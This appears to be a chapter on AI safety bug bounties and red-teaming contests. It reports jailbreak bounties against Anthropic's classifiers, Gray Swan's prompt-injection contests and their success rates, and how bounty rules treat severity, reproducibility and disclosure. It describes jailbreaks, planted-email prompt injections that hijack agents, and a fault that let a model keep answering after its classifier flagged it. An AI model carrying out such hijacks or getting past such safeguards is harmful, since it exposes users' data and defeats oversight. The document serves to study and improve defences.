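In August 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced the company's first bounty for universal jailbreaks, worth up to $15,000. The following May, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a round of about a week that offered $25,000 to people who could break a set of unreleased classifiers.

| Date | Programme | Maximum for a universal jailbreak |
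|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic's first round | $15,000 |
| February 2025 | Anthropic's public demonstration | $20,000 |
| May 2025 | Anthropic's test of unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $25,000 |
| By January 2026 | Anthropic's tests of its newest classifiers | $35,000 |
| April 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contest | $25,000 |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's standing programme | $50,000 |

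Anthropic's maximum bounty has more than doubled since 2024, and OpenAI doubled its own in eleven weeks. Cunningham and colleagues write that Anthropic wanted to encourage testers to look for universal jailbreaks rather than partial ones. Universal jailbreaks had also become slower to find. Testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each one they found for an older set of classifiers, and 100 hours on the only one they found for its replacement. At the old bounty, they would have earned nearly three-quarters less per hour for a successful search.

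### The tests of early 2025

In early 2025 Anthropic published the results of a private bounty and a public demonstration of its first classifiers. Both tested versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Anthropic has since replaced the classifiers, so the results are dated. They are still useful because Anthropic also published the number of testers, their estimated hours and the sums it paid.

For the private bounty, Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people. Sharma and colleagues count 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Over two months, these testers tried to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000 per report. The researchers estimate that the testers spent about 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval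 of 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate relies partly on testers' self-reported hours, so it may be too high.

The testers submitted 113 reports. Even when the researchers required only half the detail an unguarded model would give, no report contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report contained answers to more than five, and no tester got answers to more than six across all their reports. Anthropic still paid out $95,000. Almost $3,000 of that was for filling in surveys about working hours, and the rest was for partial successes.

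These results make the classifiers look better than they were, because this version would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which is far too strict for normal use. A system can block every jailbreak by refusing every request, so robustness is of little value unless the system also rarely refuses legitimate requests.

Other conditions of the test favoured the testers. Anthropic told them how the system worked and, for most of the programme, let them submit a second time after learning which answers had passed. The best reports mostly exploited the grading rather than the classifiers, so some of the answers that passed were probably much less useful than their scores suggest. One report did seem to describe a universal jailbreak. The researchers traced it to a software fault that let the model continue briefly after a classifier had flagged its answer, and they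 did not count it as a failure of the classifiers. This is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but an attacker could still have used the fault.

The public demonstration ran from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, who together held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline.

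Anthropic offered no prize at first. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* quoted a critic on Twitter who complained, "So you're having the community do your work for you with no reward". Two days after the launch, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. A different participant won each prize, and Anthropic also paid the other two who had passed, for a total of $55,000.

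Testers may have spent fewer hours on the demonstration than on the private bounty, but only the demonstration produced a universal jailbreak. It used different questions from the bounty, anyone could enter, and participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer had passed. Anthropic pointed out that a real attacker would have to follow the model's instructions to find out whether they worked. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and patch weaknesses as they appeared. These conditions did make the demonstration easier than a real attack, as Anthropic said, but participants had only a week, and a determined attacker could take much longer.

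### Tests of the newer classifiers

The first design used one classifier to read the user's question and another to read the model's answer. Further testing revealed weaknesses in this design, so Anthropic built classifiers that read each answer together with its question. To reduce the compute needed, it then added a first stage that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute. In the final version, the first stage uses the main model's internal activity, which takes almost no extra compute.

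Anthropic tested each design through its bounty programme. Cunningham and colleagues define a high-risk vulnerability as a jailbreak that gets passing answers to at least six of the eight questions, and a universal jailbreak as one that gets passing answers to all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
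| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The final version had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, about one per 200,000 attempts, compared with one per 53,000 for the oldest system in the table. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it. It refused very little ordinary traffic, so the objection to the 2025 prototype doesn't apply.

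The improvement is less certain than it appears in the table, because the final version faced the fewest attempts, 198,000. Testers found four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts on the oldest system. At that rate, they would find an average of 1.1 in 198,000 attempts, and none about a third of the time. The count of high-risk vulnerabilities is slightly stronger evidence. If the final version had been no better than the oldest, testers would have found one or none about 12% of the time. These calculations assume that attempts in different rounds were equally good, but Anthropic replaced half the questions for the last two systems and gave testers more help, which makes the comparison less reliable.

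Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but according to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. So the unclaimed top prize alone would have made the system look safer than it was.

Much less is known about OpenAI's results. When it announced its standing programme in July 2026, OpenAI did not disclose how many people had tested GPT-5.5, how long they had spent or whether anyone had won. It doubled the GPT-5.5 reward with less than three weeks of testing left, perhaps because nobody had yet claimed the prize, but this is only a guess.

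### Public contests

Gray Swan opened its contest platform, the Arena, in September 2024. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), the company's chief executive said that most AI products were chatbots at that time, and that competitors could usually jailbreak even the best-protected ones within about a day. Later contests have focused on agents.

The largest contest with published results ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, across 44 simulated situations, to get 22 models to break their rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on every kind of task. The UK AI Security Institute sponsored the contest with AI companies including OpenAI,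 Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Competitors did not know which model they were attacking. Automated judges assessed the attempts, human experts were available for appeals, and Gray Swan (2025) awarded $171,800 in prizes.

The contest included jailbreaks typed directly to the agent and prompt injections placed in third-party content. The injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and the direct attacks 5.7%, which may help explain why OpenAI and Google pay for reports of hijacked agents. Larger and more capable models were not consistently harder to break.

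Gray Swan then began a recurring contest on third-party prompt injection alone. It held six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection AI's report on its own model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week round with a $40,000 prize pool, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of those attempts, 8,648 succeeded. For most tasks, a competitor had to make the agent do something harmful without its final message revealing that anything had gone wrong.

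Each of the 13 models failed against some attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust, with 0.5% of attempts succeeding, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the least, with 8.5%. For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts and showed no sign of levelling off. More attempts would probably have produced more successful attacks, so the total depends partly on how long the organisers run the contest.

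The researchers warn against treating these rates as measures of safety in real use. Competitors could see the agent's conversation with its user and knew which action they had to trigger, while a real attacker would usually know neither. But each attack had only one turn to work, so the results don't cover attackers who adapt to the agent's response. When the researchers repeated successful attacks on the same model, some failed. At least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models, which suggests that many, but not all, would meet OpenAI's 50% reproducibility threshold.

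#### Counting successful attacks

A large number of successful attacks may rely on only a few distinct ideas. Gray Swan's 2025 contest awarded some of its prizes for the number of successes, which encourages competitors to reuse whatever works. In the later contest, Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates but kept near-copies. One group of 63 almost identical attacks, all from one person, worked in 21 of the 41 situations and on nine models.

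This matters if companies train their models on the results. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained a small model separately on the successful attacks from each of two automated tools. The version trained on 7,132 attacks was easier to hijack than the one trained on 4,282. In the worst case, attackers succeeded on 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11. The researchers think the larger collection consisted largely of rewordings. The test was small and used automated tools rather than human competitors, but a contest that pays by volume could have the same problem.

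Organisers can design the scoring to discourage repetition. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge* (2025) describes a contest with a $10,000 prize pool and 621 registrations. Teams earned extra points for being among the first to solve a level and for solving levels that few others had solved.

#### Results for 2026 models

Gray Swan turns attacks from its contests into benchmarks, which companies have used to test newer models. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), a second-hand source, reports results for a set of 1,130 attacks across 28 situations. With 15 attempts, attackers had a 2.0% chance of success against Claude Opus 5, 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

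These figures suggest real progress, but a fixed set of attacks becomes easier to block over time, because Gray Swan gives AI companies the successful attacks on their own models and the companies can train against them. Dziemian and colleagues note that new attacks tailored to a particular defence can easily get past it, even if it blocked every attack in an older test. They intend to keep running the contest for this reason.

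On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with a competition called Indirect Prompt Injection Black. Competitors attacked models in the kind of software that runs real agents. The $300,000 in prizes came from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, and Gray Swan planned to release new tasks weekly until 2 November. The *Beam Model Technical Report* calls it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind, though Reflection AI was a sponsor. Kahn wrote about the competition at its launch, before there were results.

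### What an unclaimed prize means

The more likely testers are to break a weak safeguard, the more an unclaimed prize suggests that the safeguard is strong. An observer might start out thinking that a safeguard is equally likely to be weak or too strong for anyone in the contest to break. If the testers would break a weak safeguard 90% of the time, an unclaimed prize should raise the observer's confidence that the safeguard is strong from 50% to 91%. If they would break a weak one only 30% of the time, that confidence should rise only to 59%. The testers' chance of breaking a weak safeguard depends on their number and skill, the time they spend and the size of the reward.

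Headline numbers can overstate how many people take part in testing. Gray Swan (2026) claims a community of more than 23,000 red-teamers, but only 464 people took part in the prompt-injection round that Dziemian and colleagues studied. Of the 405 people Anthropic invited to its first classifier bounty, fewer than half were active. Even among active competitors, a small number of skilled people disproportionately affected the results, so a contest could miss a weakness because a few of them were unavailable.

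Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. Yet the best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Someone like him might not get into a private programme that selects for experience in AI, security or biology. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* proposes a trial environment in which people without a track record could qualify by showing their skills.

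A few winners earn large rewards, but the total paid is small for the time all participants put in. Anthropic's first classifier bounty paid $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours of work, or about $20 an hour, and the public demonstration paid about $15 an hour. If one tester had won the full $35,000 for breaking the final version of the newer classifiers, that prize would also have been about $20 per hour of the whole group's work. Among the public contests, Gray Swan's 2025 competition and the $40,000 prompt-injection round each paid an average of about $86 per participant. A security engineer named Bettridge earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*.

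Many people take part for fun, for reputation or because they care about safety, so they may work hard even when the pay is low. But an expert who could earn several hundred dollars an hour elsewhere has little financial reason to spend weeks on a prize she probably won't win. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their testers, who were paid once an answer reached half the detail of an unguarded model's, might have found more powerful attacks with better incentives.

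Low pay is a bigger problem if real attackers have better tools than testers, and they may. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to attack its other models, found successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. These are OpenAI's own figures, and the attacks were prompt injections and similar tricks rather than attempts to extract biological information. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use, but a well-funded attacker could try to build something similar. The experts who broke Anthropic's two-stage classifiers had already used automated tools.

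## How does the design differ from a software security bounty?

In the invoice example, the shop's engineers can reproduce the flaw, fix it by adding one missing check and then let the researcher publish her report. Few AI failures allow all of this, so companies that pay for AI flaws have had to adapt their rules on severity, recurrence, repair, duplicates, entry and publication. Those rules help determine which failures earn a reward.

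### The reasons vendors give for refusing reports

Piao and colleagues counted the main reasons for exclusions in the 48 policies that mention AI flaws.

| Reason | Vendors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrable impact | 8 | Asana excludes bugs with "no measurable security impact" |
| Expected behaviour | 7 | Skyscanner calls some issues "acceptable behavior from LLM models" |
| Not reproducible | 5 | Meta rejects problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced" |
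| Low risk | 4 | GitHub accepts the risk as "a security/usability trade-off" |
| Not patchable | 2 | OpenAI excludes issues that "cannot be fixed directly" |

A vendor can give more than one reason, so at least 22 of the 48 gave none of these.

Requiring demonstrable impact keeps out trivial reports, such as OpenAI's examples of jailbreaks that make a model use rude language or repeat what any search engine would find. But policies like Asana's require *security* impact. The accountant's client's loss wouldn't count, even though he can prove exactly what the wrong tax figure cost him, because nobody stole a file or took over an account. When nobody could safely demonstrate impact, a company can define it in advance. Anthropic, for example, grades the model's answers to a fixed set of questions, so researchers don't have to make a pathogen to earn its reward.

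"Expected behaviour" is a harder reason for closing a report to judge, because an AI assistant has no precise specification. *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty*, a blog post on designing such programmes, points out that the assistant's job is roughly to respond helpfully. An odd answer may be something the model has always done. A company can fairly decline to pay for another example of a behaviour it already knows about, since a bounty buys information, but that doesn't show the behaviour is harmless. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, so a behaviour the company fully expects can still be a flaw. The blog post warns that researchers stop submitting if the company's AI team keeps closing reports as expected behaviour, though it gives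 no data on how often this happens.

GitHub at least gives a candid reason, that it accepts a low risk for the sake of usability. Stricter safeguards do make products less usable. Anthropic found that its 2025 prototype would have refused 44% of ordinary traffic. But a risk that is low in a chatbot may be high once the same model can send e-mail, so a vendor needs to reconsider its judgement whenever it gives the product a new tool. If the vendor is wrong, its users may also bear most of the loss.

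### Grading severity

Many software bounties grade flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The score depends on how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw and how much doing so would damage the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. The latest version, 4.0, also counts damage to connected systems, which matters for agents because they can reach many of them.

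CVSS can handle an AI flaw that ends in a conventional security breach. *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* gives the example of a prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that scored 9.3 and could work without the victim clicking on anything. CVSS is less helpful for distinguishing between attacks on models. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) applied CVSS and three other conventional systems to 56 attacks on language models, including jailbreaks, prompt injections and model extraction. The scores varied very little between types of attack. However, they combined ratings from three language models, which may have been poor at distinguishing the attacks.

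#### Microsoft's scale

In August 2023 Microsoft (2023) announced a separate severity scale for AI flaws, so that outside researchers and its own engineers could discuss them in the same terms. The scale grades the result of an attack. In a November 2024 copy of the scale, Microsoft rates a prompt injection as critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf without the user doing anything. If the user has to click on something, the rating drops to important. If the attacker can only influence the model's output, Microsoft calls the problem a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately under its responsible AI principles.

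By this standard, the planted e-mail that makes the accountant's assistant forward her clients' tax records would be critical. If the e-mail instead made the assistant state the wrong tax figure, an attacker would have caused a victim to lose money, but only by changing the output, so the attack appears to be a content issue. It would have earned nothing under Microsoft's bounty terms for its Copilot assistant as of December 2024, which required a critical or important rating. The scale therefore excludes some deliberate attacks as well as ordinary errors.

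The severity of other entries depends on how sensitive the information is. Stealing a highly confidential model is rated critical, while stealing a public one is rated low. Poisoning a model's training data is critical if the model makes decisions about other people, and low if only the attacker sees its output. Extracting the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, is out of scope whatever it contains.

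#### OWASP's scale for agents

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, has proposed a scale called AIVSS, now at version 0.8. The assessor starts with a flaw's CVSS score and gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors. These include whether it acts without human approval, how powerful its tools are, whether it keeps memories between sessions and how much its behaviour varies. The formula is:

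AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × T) × M

T is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has demonstrated it and 0.5 if it is only theoretical. M, a mitigation factor between 0.67 and 1, can reduce the final score.

Suppose the hijacked e-mail assistant has a CVSS score of 6.0 and its factors add up to 5. With a working demonstration and no reduction for mitigation, the formula adds 4 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 1.94. This raises the score to 7.9 and the flaw's severity from medium to high.

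The formula can also reverse the order of two flaws. A flaw with a CVSS score of 5.0 in an agent whose factors add up to 9 gets a final score of 9.4, while one with a CVSS score of 8.0 in an agent whose factors add up to 2 gets 8.4. OWASP intends this, because the same mistake can do more damage in a more powerful agent. But most of the factors describe the agent, so they should be similar for every flaw in it. Within one product, AIVSS will usually rank flaws in the same order as CVSS, with the scores closer together. AIVSS should therefore be more useful for comparing agents than for setting rewards in a single product's bounty.

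OWASP warns against averaging AIVSS scores because they are ordinal, meaning that a 9 is worse than an 8 but the size of the gap has no fixed meaning. Yet the AIVSS formula itself adds and multiplies scores. It also has no separate term for how often a particular attack works. Greater variability in an agent raises its AIVSS score but can disqualify a report under OpenAI's 50% threshold.

The bounty platform Bugcrowd gives prompt injection its highest priority rating, P1, and its description of prompt injection includes jailbreaks. A user's jailbreak of her own chatbot therefore gets the same rating as an attack in which a stranger steals her files. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public programmes on Bugcrowd, so companies evidently don't have to follow the platform's ratings.

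### Does the flaw recur?

The invoice flaw works every time, as most software flaws do. Some are intermittent, for instance because they depend on the exact timing of two requests. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a planted e-mail may work only some of the time. A model can also change after a researcher finds a flaw and before anyone triages it. Microsoft's Copilot terms required a flaw to work on the latest version, so an unrelated update could cost a researcher her reward.

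#### What the 50% threshold excludes

*The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* discusses an injection that works 8% of the time, far below the threshold in a rule like OpenAI's. Suppose an attacker sends it to 50 accountants who use the same assistant. If the results are independent, the chance that it fails on all 50 is 0.92^50, or about 1.5%, so the attacker succeeds at least once about 98% of the time and hijacks four assistants on average. E-mail costs almost nothing to send, so he could send many more. Even an injection that works once in 200 attempts would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 e-mails.

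The attempts may not be independent, because the company might notice the first few and block the rest. The blog post also exaggerates the danger. In its example, an agent makes a million tool calls a day, and an 8% success rate causes 80,000 unauthorised transfers. This would be true only if the agent encountered the planted text on every call. If it did so on one call in 10,000, there would be eight transfers. Even eight a day would be a serious problem, so the objection to the threshold still holds.

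A short test also can't apply the threshold accurately, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify a number of attempts. Suppose a reviewer tries an attack ten times and accepts it if it works at least five times. The reviewer will wrongly accept an attack with a true success rate of 40% about 37% of the time, and wrongly reject one with a true rate of 60% about 17% of the time. With 100 attempts, these error rates fall to about 3% and 2%.

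The errors would be worse if OpenAI relied on the researcher's own results. If she ran the ten-attempt test three times and reported only the best result, the 40% attack would pass about 75% of the time. The company has to run its own attempts to avoid this, which adds to the work of triage.

#### The case for a threshold

Someone who tries thousands of prompts will get some bizarre results, and a single success is weak evidence of what an attacker could repeat. A threshold filters out these flukes and gives researchers a clear target.

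A high success rate also makes it easier to check a fix. If an attack used to work half the time and the fix did nothing, ten attempts in a row would all fail only about 0.1% of the time. For an attack that used to work 8% of the time, the chance is 43%, and the company would need 36 attempts to bring it below 5%.

These reasons justify requiring repeated attempts, but not a threshold as high as 50%. Suppose the assistant forwards a file to a stranger once in 1,000 runs even when nobody has attacked it. A company could require at least two successes in 50 runs. That fluke would then pass about 0.1% of the time, and the 8% injection about 92%. OpenAI's exception for high-impact attacks might cover the 8% injection, but a researcher can't count on it.

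#### Alternatives to a threshold

*The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* recommends asking for the model version, the settings and a success rate over at least 20 attempts, and paying in proportion to that rate. A reviewer could then test a claim such as 12 successes in 50 attempts. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), experts instead score each flaw from 1 to 10 on severity, breadth, novelty and reproducibility. A bounty that used these scores could give an unreliable attack a lower grade without rejecting it.

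A company could also base the reward on the success rate multiplied by the harm. An injection that works 8% of the time and costs the victim £100,000 when it succeeds has an expected cost of £8,000 per attempt. One that works 80% of the time and costs £1,000 has an expected cost of £800. Under a 50% threshold, only the second would earn a reward, although the first has ten times the expected cost.

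This method has problems too, because the company and the researcher would often disagree about the harm, and the success rate can change with the agent's settings. The reward should also reflect how many times an attacker can try. A low success rate per attempt offers little protection against someone who wants information about pathogens, because he can repeat a jailbreak until it works unless the company notices and bans him.

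### Can the company fix it?

Once the shop adds its missing check, no rewording of the request can bypass it, because the check only compares the customer's identity with the invoice's owner. A filter that blocks one planted e-mail is much weaker, since the attacker can reword the instruction. Training the model on many such e-mails may lower the success rate of the whole class of attack, but rarely to zero, and the weakness may return in the next model. *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* therefore recommends that companies describe such a fix as a mitigation and publish the new success rate.

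A company can sometimes block an attack route completely by changing the software around the model. If the assistant can't send files to a new address without the accountant's approval, the wording of the planted e-mail matters much less. She might still approve the transfer by mistake, or the attacker might find an action that doesn't need approval, but engineers can build and test this change like any other software change. A flaw that is "not patchable" in the model may therefore be patchable in the product that contains it. The blog post suggests holding AI teams to a deadline for mitigations like this one, rather than for retraining the model.

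Piao and colleagues take statements such as OpenAI's to mean that vendors are selling products they acknowledge they can never fix, or at least not directly. Anthropic expanded its bounty on the more optimistic view that safeguards improve with time and attention. Its results partly support this, since testers found fewer serious jailbreaks per attempt in its later classifiers. Even if that view is right, the fact that weaknesses are hard to fix is a better reason to change what a bounty pays for than to refuse all reports. Many examples of the same weakness can help a company retrain a model, even if no single example leads to a repair.

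Another obstacle is that many companies build their products on somebody else's model. The maker of the e-mail assistant could add an approval step but might be unable to retrain the model. Piao and colleagues suggest this may be why 48% of model providers address AI flaws in their policies, but only 17% of other vendors do. They recommend that these vendors either forward reports to the model's developer or tell researchers which models they use.

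### What counts as a duplicate?

HackerOne's test of whether one fix resolves two reports is easy to apply to the invoice flaw. Two researchers who open other people's invoices in slightly different ways have found the same missing check, so adding that check resolves both reports.

Whether a prompt injection counts as a duplicate depends on how broadly the company defines the underlying flaw. All injections exploit models' tendency to follow instructions in text they were only supposed to read. If that tendency is the flaw, every injection after the first is a duplicate. Microsoft's Copilot terms excluded flaws that Microsoft already knew about, which would include this tendency. But a company that treats each wording as a new flaw will pay for the same idea repeatedly. In Gray Swan's contest, one person submitted 63 almost identical attacks.

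A company could decide whether a report is a duplicate by checking whether its fix for an earlier report also stops the later attack. But the fix may only partly work. Retraining a model on the first attack might reduce the success rate of the second from 60% to 20%, which would make the second only partly a duplicate. If the second report arrives before the company has retrained the model, it can't check this yet. The result also depends on which fix the company chooses. A filter for the first e-mail's wording might not affect the second attack, while an approval step could block both.

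Graded payments avoid some of this difficulty. *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* recommends paying five to ten times as much for a new class of attack as for a known pattern, and paying a small reward for rediscoveries so that people still report them. The novelty and breadth scores in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* could help reviewers tell new classes of attack from known patterns.

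Anthropic pays only for new jailbreaks, but its non-disclosure agreement prevents participants from looking up what others have found, so a researcher may spend weeks on a technique that Anthropic already knows. Researchers in software bounties run the same risk with unfixed flaws, but they can read published reports of older flaws.

The same jailbreak may work on models from several companies, so it could be new to one company and a duplicate at another. According to Longpre and colleagues, companies that receive a report don't share it with others by default, so the researcher has to report the flaw to each company separately. They compared the forms used by 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd had the fewest fields, with seven, and one run by the research organisation MITRE had the most, with 53. They have built a free system, FLARE-AI, that can send a single report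 to several developers and public databases.

### Who may take part?

Public software bounties accept reports from almost anyone, with exceptions such as people in countries subject to export controls. Piao and colleagues found restrictions on participants in 28% of policies that don't mention AI and 38% of those that do. OpenAI's and Google's public bounties for AI flaws are similarly open, but the biology programmes vet everyone.

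This difference makes sense because a software flaw is dangerous mainly until the company fixes it, whereas a detailed answer to a forbidden question in a biology programme remains dangerous after the company has blocked the jailbreak that produced it. Hijacking a test e-mail account doesn't create this lasting danger, so vetting is harder to justify for agent flaws.

Vetting also rules out anonymity, which may matter to people who fear losing their accounts or jobs. Only three of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared allow anonymous reports. Many of the researchers they spoke to didn't know about existing channels, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so even an open programme may miss people with something to report.

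### What may researchers publish?

Researchers and companies in conventional security usually expect to publish a flaw after it is fixed, although some programmes keep reports private. Publication lets other companies look for the same mistake in their products and lets customers check whether they have the repaired version. The CVE Program, which assigns identification numbers to publicly known flaws, recommends a number and a published record for every publicly disclosed flaw that meets its criteria, however minor.

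AI flaws fit the CVE system less well than ordinary software flaws do. The Copilot injection that scored 9.3 has a CVE number, but *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* notes that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft paid bounties for flaws in agents in 2025 and chose not to file CVEs for several of them. The post calls this defensible if the company has a written policy. A company that has only reduced an attack's success rate has no fully repaired version to announce, but customers might still want to know that an agent they rely on was recently easy to hijack.

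The non-disclosure agreements in the biology programmes go much further, and Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks that it has fixed.

The argument for secrecy is that a fix for a jailbreak is rarely complete. A published technique might work again with small changes, or on another company's model with weaker safeguards. Publishing the list of questions could help someone plan a weapon, and would make the list less useful as a test if developers could train their models on it. Publishing a software flaw after it is fixed creates fewer of these risks, because the fix adds the missing check.

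Secrecy has drawbacks as well. Other companies may remain vulnerable to a jailbreak because they never hear about it. Outside experts can't check whether a company graded a report fairly or fixed the problem, and researchers can't use their best work to find a job or build a reputation. A company also has less reason to fix a flaw quickly if nobody can reveal it. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* recommends that companies publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, with dangerous details removed, partly so that researchers can see whether payments are fair.

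Companies have a strong case for keeping the questions, the prompts and the model's answers secret, but a much weaker one for withholding the number of universal jailbreaks testers found, how long the company took to respond, or the general kind of weakness involved. Anthropic has published many of these facts about its classifiers, but it decided what to release and when. OpenAI gave no comparable figures when it turned its GPT-5.5 contest into a standing programme. Both companies could promise to publish such figures for each round without revealing how any jailbreak worked.

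### Is testing legally safe?

Companies wrote most safe harbours with conventional security in mind. IBM (2025), for example, protects good-faith testing of "a security flaw or vulnerability". This clearly covers someone who looks for the missing invoice check, but it may not cover someone who tests a chatbot for bias or tries to get it to produce forbidden instructions.

Researchers also face different practical risks. A software researcher may enter a system without permission, so she worries about anti-hacking law. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot often uses her own account, and a more immediate danger is that the company will close it. A promise not to sue is of limited use to her if she loses access to the model. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that the threat of account closure discourages safety research.

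HackerOne's voluntary safe harbour for AI research addresses part of this gap. If a company offers only a conventional safe harbour, HackerOne advises researchers to ask about borderline conduct before they begin, and to refer to best practices in security research if there is a dispute. AI testing is newer and has fewer established practices.

Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour clause in 67% of policies that mention AI flaws, compared with 18% of those that don't. Companies that mention AI tend to have more complete policies in general, and their clauses may still cover only conventional testing, so the difference doesn't show that AI researchers are better protected.

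Tests of agents often involve other companies' services. A researcher might need to send a planted e-mail through one company's mail system to an assistant made by another. OpenAI requires anyone who tests connections between its agents and outside tools to follow third parties' terms of service. *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* recommends that companies provide test accounts and list exactly which documents, mailboxes and websites a researcher may use.

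A company's promise also can't protect a tester who produces material that is illegal to possess for any reason. Someone who checks whether an image generator will create child sexual abuse material could break the law if it does. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues examined, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on reporting this kind of failure.

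## Do higher payouts change what researchers look for?

In July 2024 Google roughly tripled the top rewards in its main bug bounty, and it then received more reports of the most valuable kinds of flaw. Wang and colleagues at Google Research studied the change using the company's internal records. Their study is the best evidence on how rewards affect what security researchers look for, although it covers very few failures of AI systems.

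### Google's 2024 increase

The programme sorts Google's products into tiers by how much damage a flaw in them could do. The maximum reward in the top tier rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards in the lowest tier stayed essentially the same. Before this, Google had not substantially changed the programme's rewards since 2013.

Wang and colleagues analysed 957 distinct flaws that 487 people reported between January 2023 and December 2024. They excluded flaws from special grants and live events to avoid distorting the results. For comparison, they used two other Google programmes whose posted rewards had not changed, one for abuse of Google's products and one for its open-source software. In these programmes, 199 people reported 367 flaws.

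The simplest test was an *event study*, which here means comparing the average number of flaws per month before and after the increase. But the number might have been rising anyway. To account for this, the team also used a *regression discontinuity* design, which fits one line to the months before July 2024 and another to the months from July onwards, then measures the gap between them in July. If nothing else changed suddenly that month, the gap is the effect of the higher rewards. The team also checked whether the slope changed, because serious flaws can take months to find and the results of extra effort might only appear gradually.

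Google received reports of an average of 12.94 more flaws a month after it increased rewards, a rise of about 37%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3.86 to 22.02, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise. But the evidence that the higher rewards caused it is weak. The estimated jump in July was 10.08 flaws a month, with an interval from −8.01 to 28.16, which includes zero, and the monthly trend did not clearly change. Google had also launched a separate bounty for its cloud products in October 2024, which may have attracted attention. The overall rise disappeared when the team removed all cloud flaws from the data.

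The results for high-value flaws are more convincing than the overall figures, and the table shows both. The p-value is the probability of estimating a jump at least this large if there was no jump.

| Kind of flaw | Additional flaws per month | Estimated jump in July 2024 | p-value of the jump | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 12.94 | 10.08 | 0.27 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
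| High or critical severity | 5.45 | 6.33 | 0.42 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit | 3.17 | 3.95 | 0.067 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Top tier | 3.00 | 2.34 | 0.028 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

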